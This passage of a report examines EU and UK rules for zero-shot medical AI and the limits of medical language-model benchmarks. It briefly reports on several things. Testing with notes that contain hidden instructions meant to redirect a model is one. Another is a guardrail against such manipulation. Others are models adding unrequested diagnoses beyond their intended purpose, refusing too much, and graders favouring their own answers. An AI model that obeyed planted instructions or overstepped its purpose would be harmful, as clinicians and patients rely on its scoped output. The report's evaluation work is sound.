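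Technical performance is a device's ability to produce the intended output accurately, reliably and consistently from the input. Manufacturers can show it with software tests, curated databases and previously collected patient data, and a good benchmark could contribute. For a zero-shot product, the company would also run the same note many times, add typing errors and local abbreviations, and count how often the answer changed or was unusable. MDCG also lists cybersecurity and human factors under technical performance, so the tests should include notes with hidden instructions meant to redirect the model. The company has to do all this even though it cannot document how the model was developed. Engineers call such a component software of unknown provenance.

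If a diagnostic module appears inside a hospital's ordinary record system, MDCG expects the module's manufacturer to assess the record system's interface too, although the record system is not a device. The interface can make the module less useful, for example by showing only the first two of five diagnoses.

Clinical performance is the software's ability to give clinically relevant output when used as intended. The manufacturer should test the software on the target population, under the conditions of use and with every intended user group. MDCG suggests measures such as sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value and usability. For the diagnostic assistant, this means testing the configured system on emergency patients, with emergency doctors reading its output. If triage nurses will use it too, the company has to test it with them.

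Exam scores cannot validate a model's clinical performance, because they come from neither the target patients nor the intended users. The company should consider validating clinical performance again at every new software release, and record its reasons if it does not. It would be hard to argue that replacing the underlying model is too small a change to test.

### When existing data are enough

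A clinical investigation under the MDR is a systematic study of a device's safety or performance in people. It need not be a randomised trial. MDCG accepts retrospective analysis, which uses data from past patients, where the research does not affect anyone's care. The data must be of sufficient quality and quantity and come from the target population. A prospective study, which follows new patients, may be necessary if the software predicts a patient's future state or its output affects treatment decisions or outcomes.

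The wording leaves room for judgement. In its worked example, MDCG recommends a retrospective study for the sleep app, even though the app predicts whether a treatment will work, which seems to call for a prospective study. In another example, for software that outlines organs on CT scans and reports findings such as liver cysts, MDCG considers usability tests sufficient alongside the technical results and established knowledge of anatomy. It adds that the manufacturer could run a prospective investigation if existing scans do not cover the variety of real inputs.

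A company could therefore learn a good deal about a zero-shot assistant's accuracy by testing it on several thousand past emergency visits, using the final diagnosis as the reference standard, but it would not learn how doctors respond to the list. For a product in class IIa or IIb, the manufacturer and the notified body have to agree whether this retrospective evidence is enough. Since the assistant is meant to influence diagnosis, a careful reviewer would probably ask for prospective data.

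For a class III device, the manufacturer must include data from a clinical investigation unless an exception in Article 61 applies. The exceptions mainly cover products equivalent to a device already on the market. A manufacturer that claims equivalence to a competitor's device needs access to the competitor's data. Sharing a general model would not by itself make two assistants equivalent, because their prompts, documents and filters may differ.

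Article 61(10) also allows a manufacturer to rely on non-clinical tests alone where clinical data are not appropriate. The manufacturer must justify this from its risk analysis and still write a clinical evaluation. The provision does not override the rule for class III devices. It suits a tool that reformats a medication list far better than one that suggests a diagnosis.

### When a hospital configures the model

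Under the MDR, the manufacturer is whoever makes a device, or has it made, and markets it under their own name. As in the United States, responsibility normally falls on the company that builds a diagnostic assistant and sells it under its own brand, not on the developer of the underlying general model.

The MDR also covers devices that a health institution makes and uses itself, even if it does not market them. If a hospital writes a diagnostic prompt, connects the model to its records and tells its doctors to use the result, the hospital has given the model a medical purpose. But a doctor who types a case into a general chatbot on their own initiative has not made a device.

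Under Article 16, a hospital can also take on a manufacturer's duties by giving a CE-marked device a new intended purpose. For example, it might buy a device that writes up consultations and add an instruction to propose a diagnosis at the end of each note. The original manufacturer's evidence would not cover that function.

Article 5(5) exempts devices that hospitals make and use in-house from most of the MDR, including review by a notified body, on several conditions. The hospital may not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale. It must have a suitable quality management system, publish a declaration about the device, and review experience from clinical use. It must also document why no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance.

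That last condition will become harder to meet as companies obtain CE marks for similar assistants. A lower price would probably not count as a patient need. Under the ban on transfer, a hospital also cannot simply pass its configured system to another member of its group that is a separate legal entity. How much a hospital must do to have "made" software is also open to argument, including whether writing two lines of instructions for a bought model is enough.

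Under the exemption, the hospital must still meet the MDR's general safety and performance requirements, so it has to be able to show that the system does what it is meant to do and that its benefits outweigh its risks. It can do this without an outside reviewer, so the quality of its own tests matters more.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The AI Act applies on top of the MDR. The *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025), written jointly by the MDCG and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board, explains that medical AI is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a medical device or a safety component of one and needs assessment by a notified body. A diagnostic assistant in class IIa or above meets both conditions. The AI Act does not raise the device's class under the MDR.

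Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks to fundamental rights as well as to health, check their data for bias, keep automatic logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Many of these requirements overlap with device law, and manufacturers may keep a single set of technical documentation for both.

The data rules are the hardest for zero-shot products to meet. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. A company building on a commercial general model can meet this standard for its test cases, but it usually cannot show that the training data meet it. In June 2025, the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) put off addressing how these rules apply to medical devices until after the European Commission had issued general guidelines.

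Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the start of the AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Most of the Act's transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, have applied since 2 August 2026.

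The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that industry groups wanted more than a delay and campaigned for a single route through device law, and that the European Parliament proposed a version of this during the negotiations. The final compromise kept medical devices under both the AI Act and device law, but gave the Commission power to limit AI Act requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones. It also narrowed the term "safety component", so that an AI feature that merely assists users or improves efficiency is not high-risk unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The narrower definition does little to exempt a diagnostic assistant, which is a device in its own right.

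Under Article 25 of the AI Act, anyone who makes a general-purpose system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes its "provider", the party that carries the main duties. A company that turns a general chatbot into a class IIa diagnostic assistant would be its provider, even if it changed only the prompt.

A hospital that did the same could stay within the in-house exemption, because MDCG does not count in-house devices as high-risk under Article 6(1). But Annex III of the AI Act separately lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so a hospital's own triage system could be high-risk even if the exemption covers it. The duties for Annex III uses start on 2 December 2027, earlier than those under Article 6(1).

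### The reform of the MDR

On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the MDR. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, traces the proposal to an evaluation that found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks in the current rules.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would make its largest change for software by amending the AI Act's list of product laws. Taylor Wessing explains that device law would become the main framework for medical devices, and the AI Act would apply to them only to a limited extent. Notified bodies would check AI-specific requirements as part of their ordinary assessment. The reform would give the industry much of what it failed to obtain in the 2026 amendment.

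*Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, a September 2026 trade column by Trevino, also lists looser classification rules for certain devices and an end to fixed five-year recertification. If a product built on a general model moved from class IIa to class I, it would no longer need a notified body, so nobody outside the company would review its evidence before sale. Without recertification every five years, outsiders would have one fewer occasion to check whether the original evidence still applied to the current model.

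The reform had not become law by 6 December 2026. It follows the ordinary legislative procedure (European Parliament, 2025), so the Parliament and the Council of member states have to agree on one text. On 25 November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the Parliament would vote in December. The Parliament's public health committee had adopted its position by 3 December, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. It largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Until the Parliament and the Council agree, Rule 11 and Article 61 apply as they stand.

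### Testing intended purpose in the UK's AI Airlock

European device law is based on the assumption that a manufacturer can state a product's purpose and build the product to keep to it. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) examined that assumption with language-model products in its AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators test how existing rules work. Great Britain still uses rules derived from older EU directives, so the results are not interpretations of the MDR, but intended purpose is just as central to the British rules. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products, two of which were used to examine this assumption.

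The digital clinic Numan offers its health coach, Nu, as a wellness tool and wanted to add explanations of users' own blood tests. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports that regulators, clinicians, companies and patient representatives discussed the case in February 2026 and found it hard to draw the boundary between wellness and medical use. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is ordinary lifestyle advice, but they thought it could be medical advice for someone taking obesity medication. They were also unsure whether telling a user that they are anaemic, rather than low in iron, amounts to a diagnosis.

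When participants assessed concrete products, they relied far more on what the product did than on its wording, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). They tended to see "You have this disease" as medical and "You may have this disease" as less so, but one line in the prompt could make a model write "may" every time. Nu's features each looked low-risk alone, but a coach that remembers a user's history, interprets blood results and tailors its advice to a disease looked like a medical device. A manufacturer that reviews each new feature separately could miss this combined effect.

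The other product, TORTUS, listens to consultations and uses a language model to write the clinical notes and letters. Its maker has registered it as a documentation tool in class I, the lowest risk class. But a model can add clinical judgement that nobody asked for. If a patient describes chest tightness on the stairs and the note says "angina", although the doctor never used the word, the software has suggested a diagnosis.

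About 39% of real-world notes contained output outside the intended purpose without active guardrails, compared with 20% with them. The company ran and analysed the tests itself, according to MHRA's *Phase 2 Candidate Case Studies* (2026), and other products may do better or worse. Still, a developer has little reason to exaggerate how often its own product goes beyond its intended purpose. MHRA concluded that disclaimers do not stop a generative model from doing so. It recommended updating the UK's guidance on intended purpose and on which software counts as a device. Members of its expert committee also pointed out that nobody verifies the purpose statements of class I devices when they enter the market.

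The MHRA workshop also discussed a drawback of stricter guardrails. If a regulated product refuses too many questions, patients may turn to a general chatbot that answers them all. Human review is also an imperfect safeguard. TORTUS reached a precision of 0.989 in live use, or roughly one error per hundred items, and participants worried that clinicians who rarely see a mistake will stop checking the notes.

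The company also tested two safety mechanisms offline and in a shadow run on real consultations. The Shell, which removes invented content, worked well in both. The Context Guardrail, which is meant to stop users from manipulating the model with hostile instructions, greatly reduced out-of-scope output offline. It had no significant effect on the real consultations because the clinicians were not trying to manipulate the model.

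## What medical benchmarks for language models measure and miss

A benchmark score is often the first, and sometimes the only, thing a hospital learns about a general model. What the hospital can learn from the score depends on how researchers build and score the test.

### How researchers build and score a benchmark

The simplest benchmarks reuse exam questions. MedQA-USMLE, for example, has 1,273 test questions from the US medical licensing exam, each with a short patient history and four possible answers. The model receives the question, the options and a standard instruction. A script compares the model's choice with the answer key, and the score is the share of correct answers.

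By 2024, models already scored well above the pass mark on licensing exams, as Hager, Jungmann and colleagues noted in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (2024). *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models on MedQA-USMLE and three similar question sets in September 2026. All 14 beat the licensing exam's 60% pass mark. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna both reached 94.7%, above the human-expert baseline, so the test now does little to distinguish the best models.

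Open-ended answers need a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader applies to each answer. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) rated answers from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Accuracy counted for 40% of the score, clinical reasoning for 30%, and thoroughness and clinical relevance for 15% each. An answer with 2 for accuracy and 4 for everything else would score 3.2, above the midpoint of the scale, even if its diagnosis was wrong. The surgeon who led the grading also judged separately whether acting on each answer would be acceptable care, which guards against this. Doctors cannot read many thousands of answers, so large benchmarks often use another language model to grade them.

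A simulated encounter covers a whole consultation. One language model plays a patient from a script, while the model under test asks questions, orders examinations and records a diagnosis. Scoring can then cover the questions and examinations as well as the diagnosis.

### An early test on real hospital records

Hager and colleagues showed in 2024 that exam results can be a poor guide to how well models handle real cases. They used the records of 2,400 patients at a Boston hospital who had appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation, diverticulitis or pancreatitis. Data-use rules barred them from sending the records to GPT-4, so they tested models built on Llama 2, Meta's open model. These models had matched ChatGPT on medical licensing questions.

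On 80 of the patients, with all the necessary findings supplied, the models' average accuracy was 16 to 25 percentage points below that of four hospital doctors. The researchers then gave the models only the patient's history and let them request examinations, blood tests and scans. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy fell from 58.8% to 45.5%, and that of two other models fell by 11 and 13 percentage points. The models often reached a diagnosis without ordering the tests that guidelines require. Llama 2 Chat recognised only 26.5% of low laboratory values as low, although the normal range was given next to each one.

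### Simulated consultations in 2026

*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models in simulated patient encounters. Clinicians in Canada and China wrote 333 cases, each with a patient script, a set of clinical tools and a hidden scoring key. The model had 32 turns, including tool calls. To succeed, it had to make the right diagnosis, use every required tool, order the right things with those tools, and ask about every topic on the clinicians' list. The median case required five tools and four topics.

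| Model | Met all requirements | Right diagnosis | Used all required tools | Required topics raised (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.4% | 90.7% | 44.1% | 89.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.8% | 90.7% | 49.8% | 84.4% |
| GPT-6-astra | 24.3% | 87.4% | 39.3% | 88.0% |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 18.9% | 80.8% | 53.8% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.9% | 66.4% | 12.9% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 3.6% | 84.4% | 8.7% | 78.3% |

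The 31 models averaged 73.6% on diagnostic accuracy but 13.4% on success. Most failures involved a missing tool. GPT-5.3-codex named the right disease in 84.4% of cases but completed the required tests and actions in only 8.7%.

The size of this gap depends partly on the scoring method and the turn limit. The scoring program checks whether a required tool's name appears in the log, not whether the result was useful, and some tools return default or mock results. The turn limit affected one model, Grok-4.7, which succeeded in 22% of a sample of 50 tasks under the normal limit and 50% with a limit of 45 steps, while its diagnostic accuracy stayed at 78%. For the other four models in that comparison, the changes were small enough to be due to chance. Fang and colleagues give no scores for doctors working under the same rules, so it is hard to know what a good score would be. Even so, the models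 clearly skip steps that clinicians consider necessary, which a diagnosis score alone would not show.

### Hard cases and fresh cases

Sharma and colleagues selected 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic, that each had a feature they expected to mislead a model, such as an easily overlooked second fracture. Nearly all included an X-ray or other image. Seven systems, among them ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Fable 5, answered each case once through their public apps. They passed 47 of 224 attempts, or 21%. Microsoft Copilot and Sarvam 105B did best, with 8 of 32 each, but the differences were too small to support a ranking. None of the failed answers expressed uncertainty.

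Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed *LiveClin* to keep test material out of the models' training data. They took 1,407 case reports published in journals in the first half of 2025 and used OpenAI's o3 to turn each into a series of ten-option questions, running from the first visit to follow-up. The questions were checked by 239 doctors. A model passes a case only if it gets every question right. O3 and GPT-5 led the 26 models tested, and the top score was 35.7% of cases passed.

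That figure is better than it sounds because the average case has 4.69 questions, so a model that got 80% of questions right would pass only about 35% of cases if its errors were independent. On a sample of 100 cases, GPT-5 and o3 did slightly better than attending physicians and worse than chief physicians. The o3 result warrants some caution because o3 wrote the questions. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5 and o3.

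### Finding errors in clinical notes

A benchmark's scoring rule can make a weak model look adequate. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) tested 15 open models, including Llama 3.1-70B and Qwen 3-32B, on notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. The notes came in pairs that differed by one sentence, which might name the right bacterium in one note and a wrong one in the other. The models read each note separately and decided whether it contained an error.

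Researchers often summarise such results with F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number. If half the notes contain errors, a model that flags every note gets an F1 of 0.67 without distinguishing between them. Zhang and Beheshti instead counted the pairs in which the model flagged the note with the error and cleared the correct one. Random guessing would achieve this in 25% of pairs, and 13 of the 15 models did worse, although many had F1 scores above 0.6. Gemma 3-4B flagged 94% of the notes with errors, but also 93% of those without.

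GPT-5 mini, the only commercial model tested, got 42.3% of pairs right on one English set, compared with 24.3% for the best open model. A hospital can guard against this scoring problem by asking for sensitivity and specificity separately, and for paired results where they exist.

### Questions seen in training

Public exam questions circulate widely online, so a model may have seen them and their answers in training, which researchers call contamination. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a simple check that searches the web for the exact question and answer. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) describes a statistical test based on the order of the examples. A model that has never seen a benchmark should assign its examples the same overall probability in any order, so a higher probability for the published order suggests contamination. This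 test needs access to the model's probabilities, which a hospital may not have.

Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer choices and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four. Their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memorization probably explains only a small part of their exam scores, although they may have seen some of those questions too.

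LiveClin's results suggest a larger effect. GPT-5 passed up to 45.0% of older cases but nearly ten percentage points fewer of those published after its training cutoff. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to contamination and partly to changes in medical knowledge. Because o3 wrote new questions for the benchmark, GPT-5's training data could have included the case reports but not the questions.

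Using new or secret cases can largely remove this problem, but the benchmark then needs constant upkeep. Wang and colleagues plan to replace their whole set every six months. Sharma and colleagues keep 28 of their 32 cases unpublished but have already entered them into seven companies' apps.

### Facts supplied in advance

Researchers can test a model on the same cases twice, once with the facts supplied and once with the model having to find them, to measure how much supplying the facts helps. The Llama 2 models scored 11 to 13 points lower when they had to find the facts. In KlinikeBench, DeepSeek-v4-pro diagnosed 63.9% of cases correctly from a written summary and 29.4% in conversation. GPT-5.4 did 12.9 points better in conversation, perhaps because it could order tests that the summary left out. A hospital therefore can't use a score on complete cases to predict how a particular model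 will do when it has to gather the facts itself.

Simulated encounters remove much of this problem but add another, since the patient is also a language model. On 50 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 8% of cases with GPT-5.4-mini as the patient and 24% with GPT-5.4. Some of that difference may be chance, because changing the patient model required new conversations. Benchmarks built from hospital records have a different limit, because they contain no result to return if the model orders a test that the patient's doctors never ordered.

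### Multiple-choice cues

A list of options can lead a model to a diagnosis it would not have produced without them. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, with Claude Sonnet 5 grading the free-text answers. Some of the drop may come from the questions, since exam writers assume that the reader can see the options.

Open questions are sometimes easier than multiple-choice ones. Sharma and colleagues put six of their cases to the seven systems in both formats, and 16 of the 42 verdicts changed with the format. Ten were passes only as open questions, and six only as multiple choice. A system can pass an open question by mentioning every reasonable plan, but it has to commit to one plan in a multiple-choice question. Benchmark designers can remove this effect by using the format in which staff will use the model.

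### Sensitivity to wording

Small changes to the instructions can alter the results. When Hager and colleagues asked for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis", accuracy on individual diseases rose by as much as 7.0 points or fell by as much as 10.6, depending on the model. Reordering the test results changed one model's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 points. Zhang and Beheshti tried two prompts with two sampling methods, and Llama 3.1-70B's share of correct pairs on one English set ranged from 9.0% to 45.2% across the four combinations.

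These are older or smaller models, and the newest ones may be less sensitive to wording. Researchers can test this by running every case under several wordings and reporting the spread in results. A benchmark run this way can show how much a model's performance varies with wording, but not how the model will perform with a hospital's own prompt.

### Graders that share the model's errors

A language model that grades answers may approve mistakes it would make itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, warns that a GPT-based grader can miss errors that GPT models commonly make. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher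 than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average, and the bias appeared with or without a rubric.

A grader that favours its own answers may still catch dangerous errors. *CLExEval* (2026) provides more direct evidence that graders can miss them. GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, passed nearly half of the answers that clinicians agreed had failed. However, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) cites studies in which automated graders agreed well with expert physicians, but adds that the grader must itself be validated.

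Doctors can check automated grades by regrading a random sample of answers without seeing those grades. Ansari and colleagues also recommend panels of graders from different model families. GPT-6-astra's success rate on the same 50 transcripts ranged from 20% to 32% depending on which model Fang and colleagues used to check whether the required topics had come up. A mixed panel would reduce such effects, but doctors would still need to do some checking because different companies' models also share errors. On nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases in ClinEdge, most of the systems chose the same wrong option.

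### Proxy outcomes

A benchmark measures a proxy for the result a hospital cares about. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a study by Abaluck and colleagues of health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria. With a language model's help, the workers reconsidered their tests and diagnoses, and they preferred the notes written with the model. But they did not get better at directing tests to the patients who needed them.

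Medical benchmarks measure proxies for patient outcomes, such as whether a model gives the right diagnosis. To find out whether a proxy is misleading, researchers have to measure it and the real outcome in the same study. A better benchmark can use a closer proxy, such as whether the model chooses the right treatment, but it still won't show whether patients recover.

### Whether some assumptions are beyond any benchmark

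Raman and colleagues generalize this point by dividing the assumptions behind a benchmark into two groups. Task assumptions concern the conversation, such as who writes the questions and how many turns the model gets. Researchers can test these by collecting real conversations, and can then improve the benchmark. Outcome assumptions concern what happens outside the conversation, such as whether a patient follows the advice. Raman and colleagues argue that no benchmark, however good, can show whether these hold.

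Raman and colleagues illustrate the argument with a trial by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios. The models identified the condition in 95% of cases from complete descriptions by doctors, 83% from single messages written by patients, and 64% from conversations over several turns. Real users named the condition with the model's help in 34% of cases. Raman and colleagues attribute the 31-point drop from 95% to 64% to task assumptions and the 30-point drop from 64% to 34% to outcome assumptions.

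The even split is less reliable than it looks because nobody directly measured how much of the last 30 points came from what users did with the advice. Those points are what remains after the first two steps, so they also include anything those steps failed to capture. Raman and colleagues accept that the numbers come from one study and may not generalise.

The claim is also partly true by definition, since outcome assumptions are defined as the ones that need outcome data. A benchmark could add simulated users who misunderstand or ignore advice as often as real people do, but researchers would first have to observe real people to learn how often that happens, and then check the simulation against them. The benchmark might then substitute for outcome data for a while, much as drug trials measure blood pressure instead of counting strokes. It seems right to make the weaker claim that a benchmark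 cannot establish its own link to patient outcomes but can rely on one that other studies have established.

Better models will still need to be studied with real users. A future model might explain its advice so clearly that nearly everyone follows it, but only such a study would show that.

Raman and colleagues also propose BenchmarkCards, on which a benchmark's makers record who wrote the cases, whether the cases contain all the facts, who makes the final decision and what outcome the score measures. A hospital then notes which of these match its own setting. Nobody has yet shown that the cards lead to better decisions, but they cover useful questions to ask a supplier.

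### Why low scores can mislead too

Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their failure rates as everyday error rates. Suppose cases like theirs make up 2% of a clinic's patients, and a model fails on 79% of them and on 3% of everyone else. Its overall failure rate would be about 4.5%. ClinEdge does not measure how often a model fails on the other 98%. It also does not compare models with doctors, and its makers disclose that they may sell testing on the unpublished cases.

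Models are also improving quickly. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Hager, built a larger version of the 2024 test from the same hospital database, with 10,000 cases and 19 conditions. The model again has to request each examination. The larger models reached 82% to 88%, compared with 45% to 55% for the Llama 2 models in 2024. This comparison is rough because the cases differ and the new set includes only admissions with enough recorded evidence for a diagnosis. Still, the improvement is large enough that the 2024 accuracy figures are a poor guide to current models' accuracy.

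Progress is less consistent on complete consultations. In KlinikeBench, GPT-5.4 met all the requirements in 23.4% of cases and its successor, GPT-5.5, in 16.8%, although GPT-5.5 diagnosed more cases correctly. A hospital cannot assume that an upgrade will improve every part of a task.

### What a hospital can infer from a score

A high score shows that a model can do the benchmark's task under the benchmark's conditions. This is a good reason to test the model further, especially if the cases were new, the questions were open-ended and doctors checked the grading. However, the score is not an error rate for the hospital's own patients. A model that scores 95% on licensing questions could be wrong far more or far less than 5% of the time on the hospital's referral letters.

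The meaning of a low score depends on the test cases and on why the model failed. If the test closely resembles the planned use and doctors do well on the same cases, the hospital has good reason to reject that version of the model. If the cases were chosen for their difficulty, the hospital can use the low score to decide what to look for in its own testing, such as missed second injuries or unnecessary operations. If the model ran out of turns or used the wrong tool, the hospital should find out whether its own system would impose the same limits.

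Small differences between models' scores deserve little weight. For example, Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Opus 5.5 on KlinikeBench by about two cases out of 333. The hospital should also check that the score belongs to the version it would use. Nananukul and Kejriwal record the exact model identifier and time of every request, which makes this check possible. If a supplier cannot give the version and date behind a score, the hospital cannot tell whether the score applies to the product on offer.

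## Zero-shot use on medical images and patient records

General models can process scans and hospital records zero-shot in several ways. An image-text model compares a scan with written labels, while a vision-language model answers questions about it. A patient-record model generates many possible continuations of a patient's record and counts how often an event occurs in them. All three can output a figure such as "80% risk", but the number means something different in each case and can be wrong for different reasons.

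### Comparing a scan with written labels

An image-text model has one encoder that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and another that does the same for a phrase. Developers train the two on images paired with text, such as X-rays and their radiology reports, so that matching pairs get similar vectors. Muneer, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging*, explain that such a model can then classify chest X-rays for pneumonia or an enlarged heart without training on labelled images of every condition. The steps are:

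1. The hospital writes a label for each possible answer, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia".
2. The model computes a vector v for the scan and a vector tₖ for each label k.
3. It measures how similar the scan is to each label, using the cosine of the angle between the vectors: sₖ = (v · tₖ) / (|v| |tₖ|).
4. It converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1: pₖ = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ). The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how much a small difference in similarity matters.
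5. The software flags the scan if the share for "pneumonia" is above a threshold.

Suppose τ is 0.01 and a scan has a similarity of 0.30 to "pneumonia" and 0.28 to "no pneumonia". The share for pneumonia is 88%. Changing the second label to "normal chest X-ray", with a similarity of 0.31, lowers the share to 27%. Keeping the original labels but adding "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung), with a similarity of 0.30, lowers it to 47%, although a patient can have both conditions. With a threshold of 50%, the software would flag the scan only under the original labels. With a threshold of 25%, it would flag the scan under all three sets of labels.

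These shares are therefore not probabilities of disease, and the hospital needs labelled scans to choose the wording and the threshold.

The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of a radiology model, credits CheXzero, an image-text model from 2022, with expert-level detection after training only on X-rays and their unannotated reports. It also notes that most work in the field concerns chest X-rays. Muneer and colleagues warn that accuracy often drops significantly on data from outside the training sources. They also found that models trained on labelled examples still did best at segmentation (outlining organs or tumours).

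### Asking a question about an image

A vision-language model turns an image into vectors, which a language model processes together with a question to generate an answer. This is more flexible than matching images to labels, since the user can add the patient's history or ask a follow-up question. But the model can produce a plausible answer from the question alone, without using the image.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested whether models use the image by asking 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital. They asked about each finding with the original X-ray and again with another patient's X-ray for which the correct answer was the opposite. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed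 its answers about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it changed. Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B did use the image, but they kept about half of their originally correct answers after the swap made those answers wrong.

That does not prove the vision-language models took those answers from the question. The researchers ran the same test on a conventional classifier, which was trained on labelled X-rays and receives only the image. It kept about 40% of its correct answers after the swap, so it must have misread many of the replacement X-rays. Those models probably misread many of them too.

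A model can score high on questions about medical images without seeing them. MedGemma-27B-text, a text-only model, scored 55.3% overall, higher than two of the five vision-language models. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8% because it nearly always answered yes. A hospital's test set should therefore include scans without the finding.

The trained classifier did best on questions about whether a finding was present, with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 68.5%, where guessing gives 50%. In a separate comparison on 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%. The study tested only open-weight models, so it provides little evidence about the strongest commercial ones.

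### Commercial models on difficult scans

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial models in August 2025 on 50 difficult cases, each with one X-ray, CT or MRI image. The models had to name the single most specific diagnosis. Radiologists averaged 83% and trainees 45%. GPT-5 reached 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%, o3 23%, Grok-4 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 1%. Changing how much GPT-5 reasoned before answering made little difference.

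The gap has since narrowed. CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, an update from the same team, reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% on the same cases with the same prompt, above the trainees but well below the radiologists. The cases were deliberately hard, so these figures don't measure error rates on everyday scans.

The original prompt also forbade models from expressing uncertainty, which could hide an ability to recognise doubtful cases. A 2026 version of the test lets a model answer "I don't know" and asks it to rate its confidence from 0 to 4. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that radiologists scored 988.7 of 2,000 possible points on 200 cases, while the best of 16 models scored 758. Many models gave wrong findings with full confidence. A hospital where radiologists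 check only the low-confidence answers would miss those errors.

### Images in orthopaedics

*The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, December 2025) tested 17 models zero-shot on bone and joint problems, using national exam questions and 203 real cases from eight hospitals. Eleven were vision-language models and six could read only text.

GPT-4o correctly answered 95.0% of the multiple-choice questions about written clinical notes. The vision-language models scored between 20% and 40% when choosing one of five diagnoses from an X-ray, CT or MRI image, where guessing would score 20%. On open questions that combined images with the patient's history, the best of them scored below 60%. The text-only models received the radiologist's report instead of the image. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, got 70.0% of the diagnoses right, so reading the image was probably the main difficulty.

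The researchers then paired patient histories with images of the wrong body part, such as a knee injury with an MRI of a shoulder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 35.0% of these mismatches and GPT-4o detected 8.8%. A hospital could easily repeat this test with its own images to learn whether the system can detect a scan filed under the wrong patient or examination.

Models trained on medical data had no consistent advantage. LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo, for example, scored no more than 15% on the open questions. A medical label on a general model is therefore a poor guide to how well it does a particular task. The study has no scores from orthopaedic specialists on the same questions, so it cannot show how far the models were behind them. It also used flat images instead of full MRI scans.

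GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and newer models read some images much better. In October 2026, *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* reported that GPT-6 scored over 85% in almost every setting, including zero-shot, when judging whether medical images line up correctly. Models only a few months older were sometimes barely better than chance. Smaller models fine-tuned for the task matched or beat the leading general models on the tasks they had trained on, but did much worse in unfamiliar settings.

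Purpose-built models can still outperform zero-shot models on narrow tasks. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Scientific Reports* in which zero-shot models did worse than a trained image classifier at detecting wrist fractures in children. A hospital that wants to detect one kind of fracture should therefore include a purpose-built product in its comparison.

### Generating a patient's possible futures

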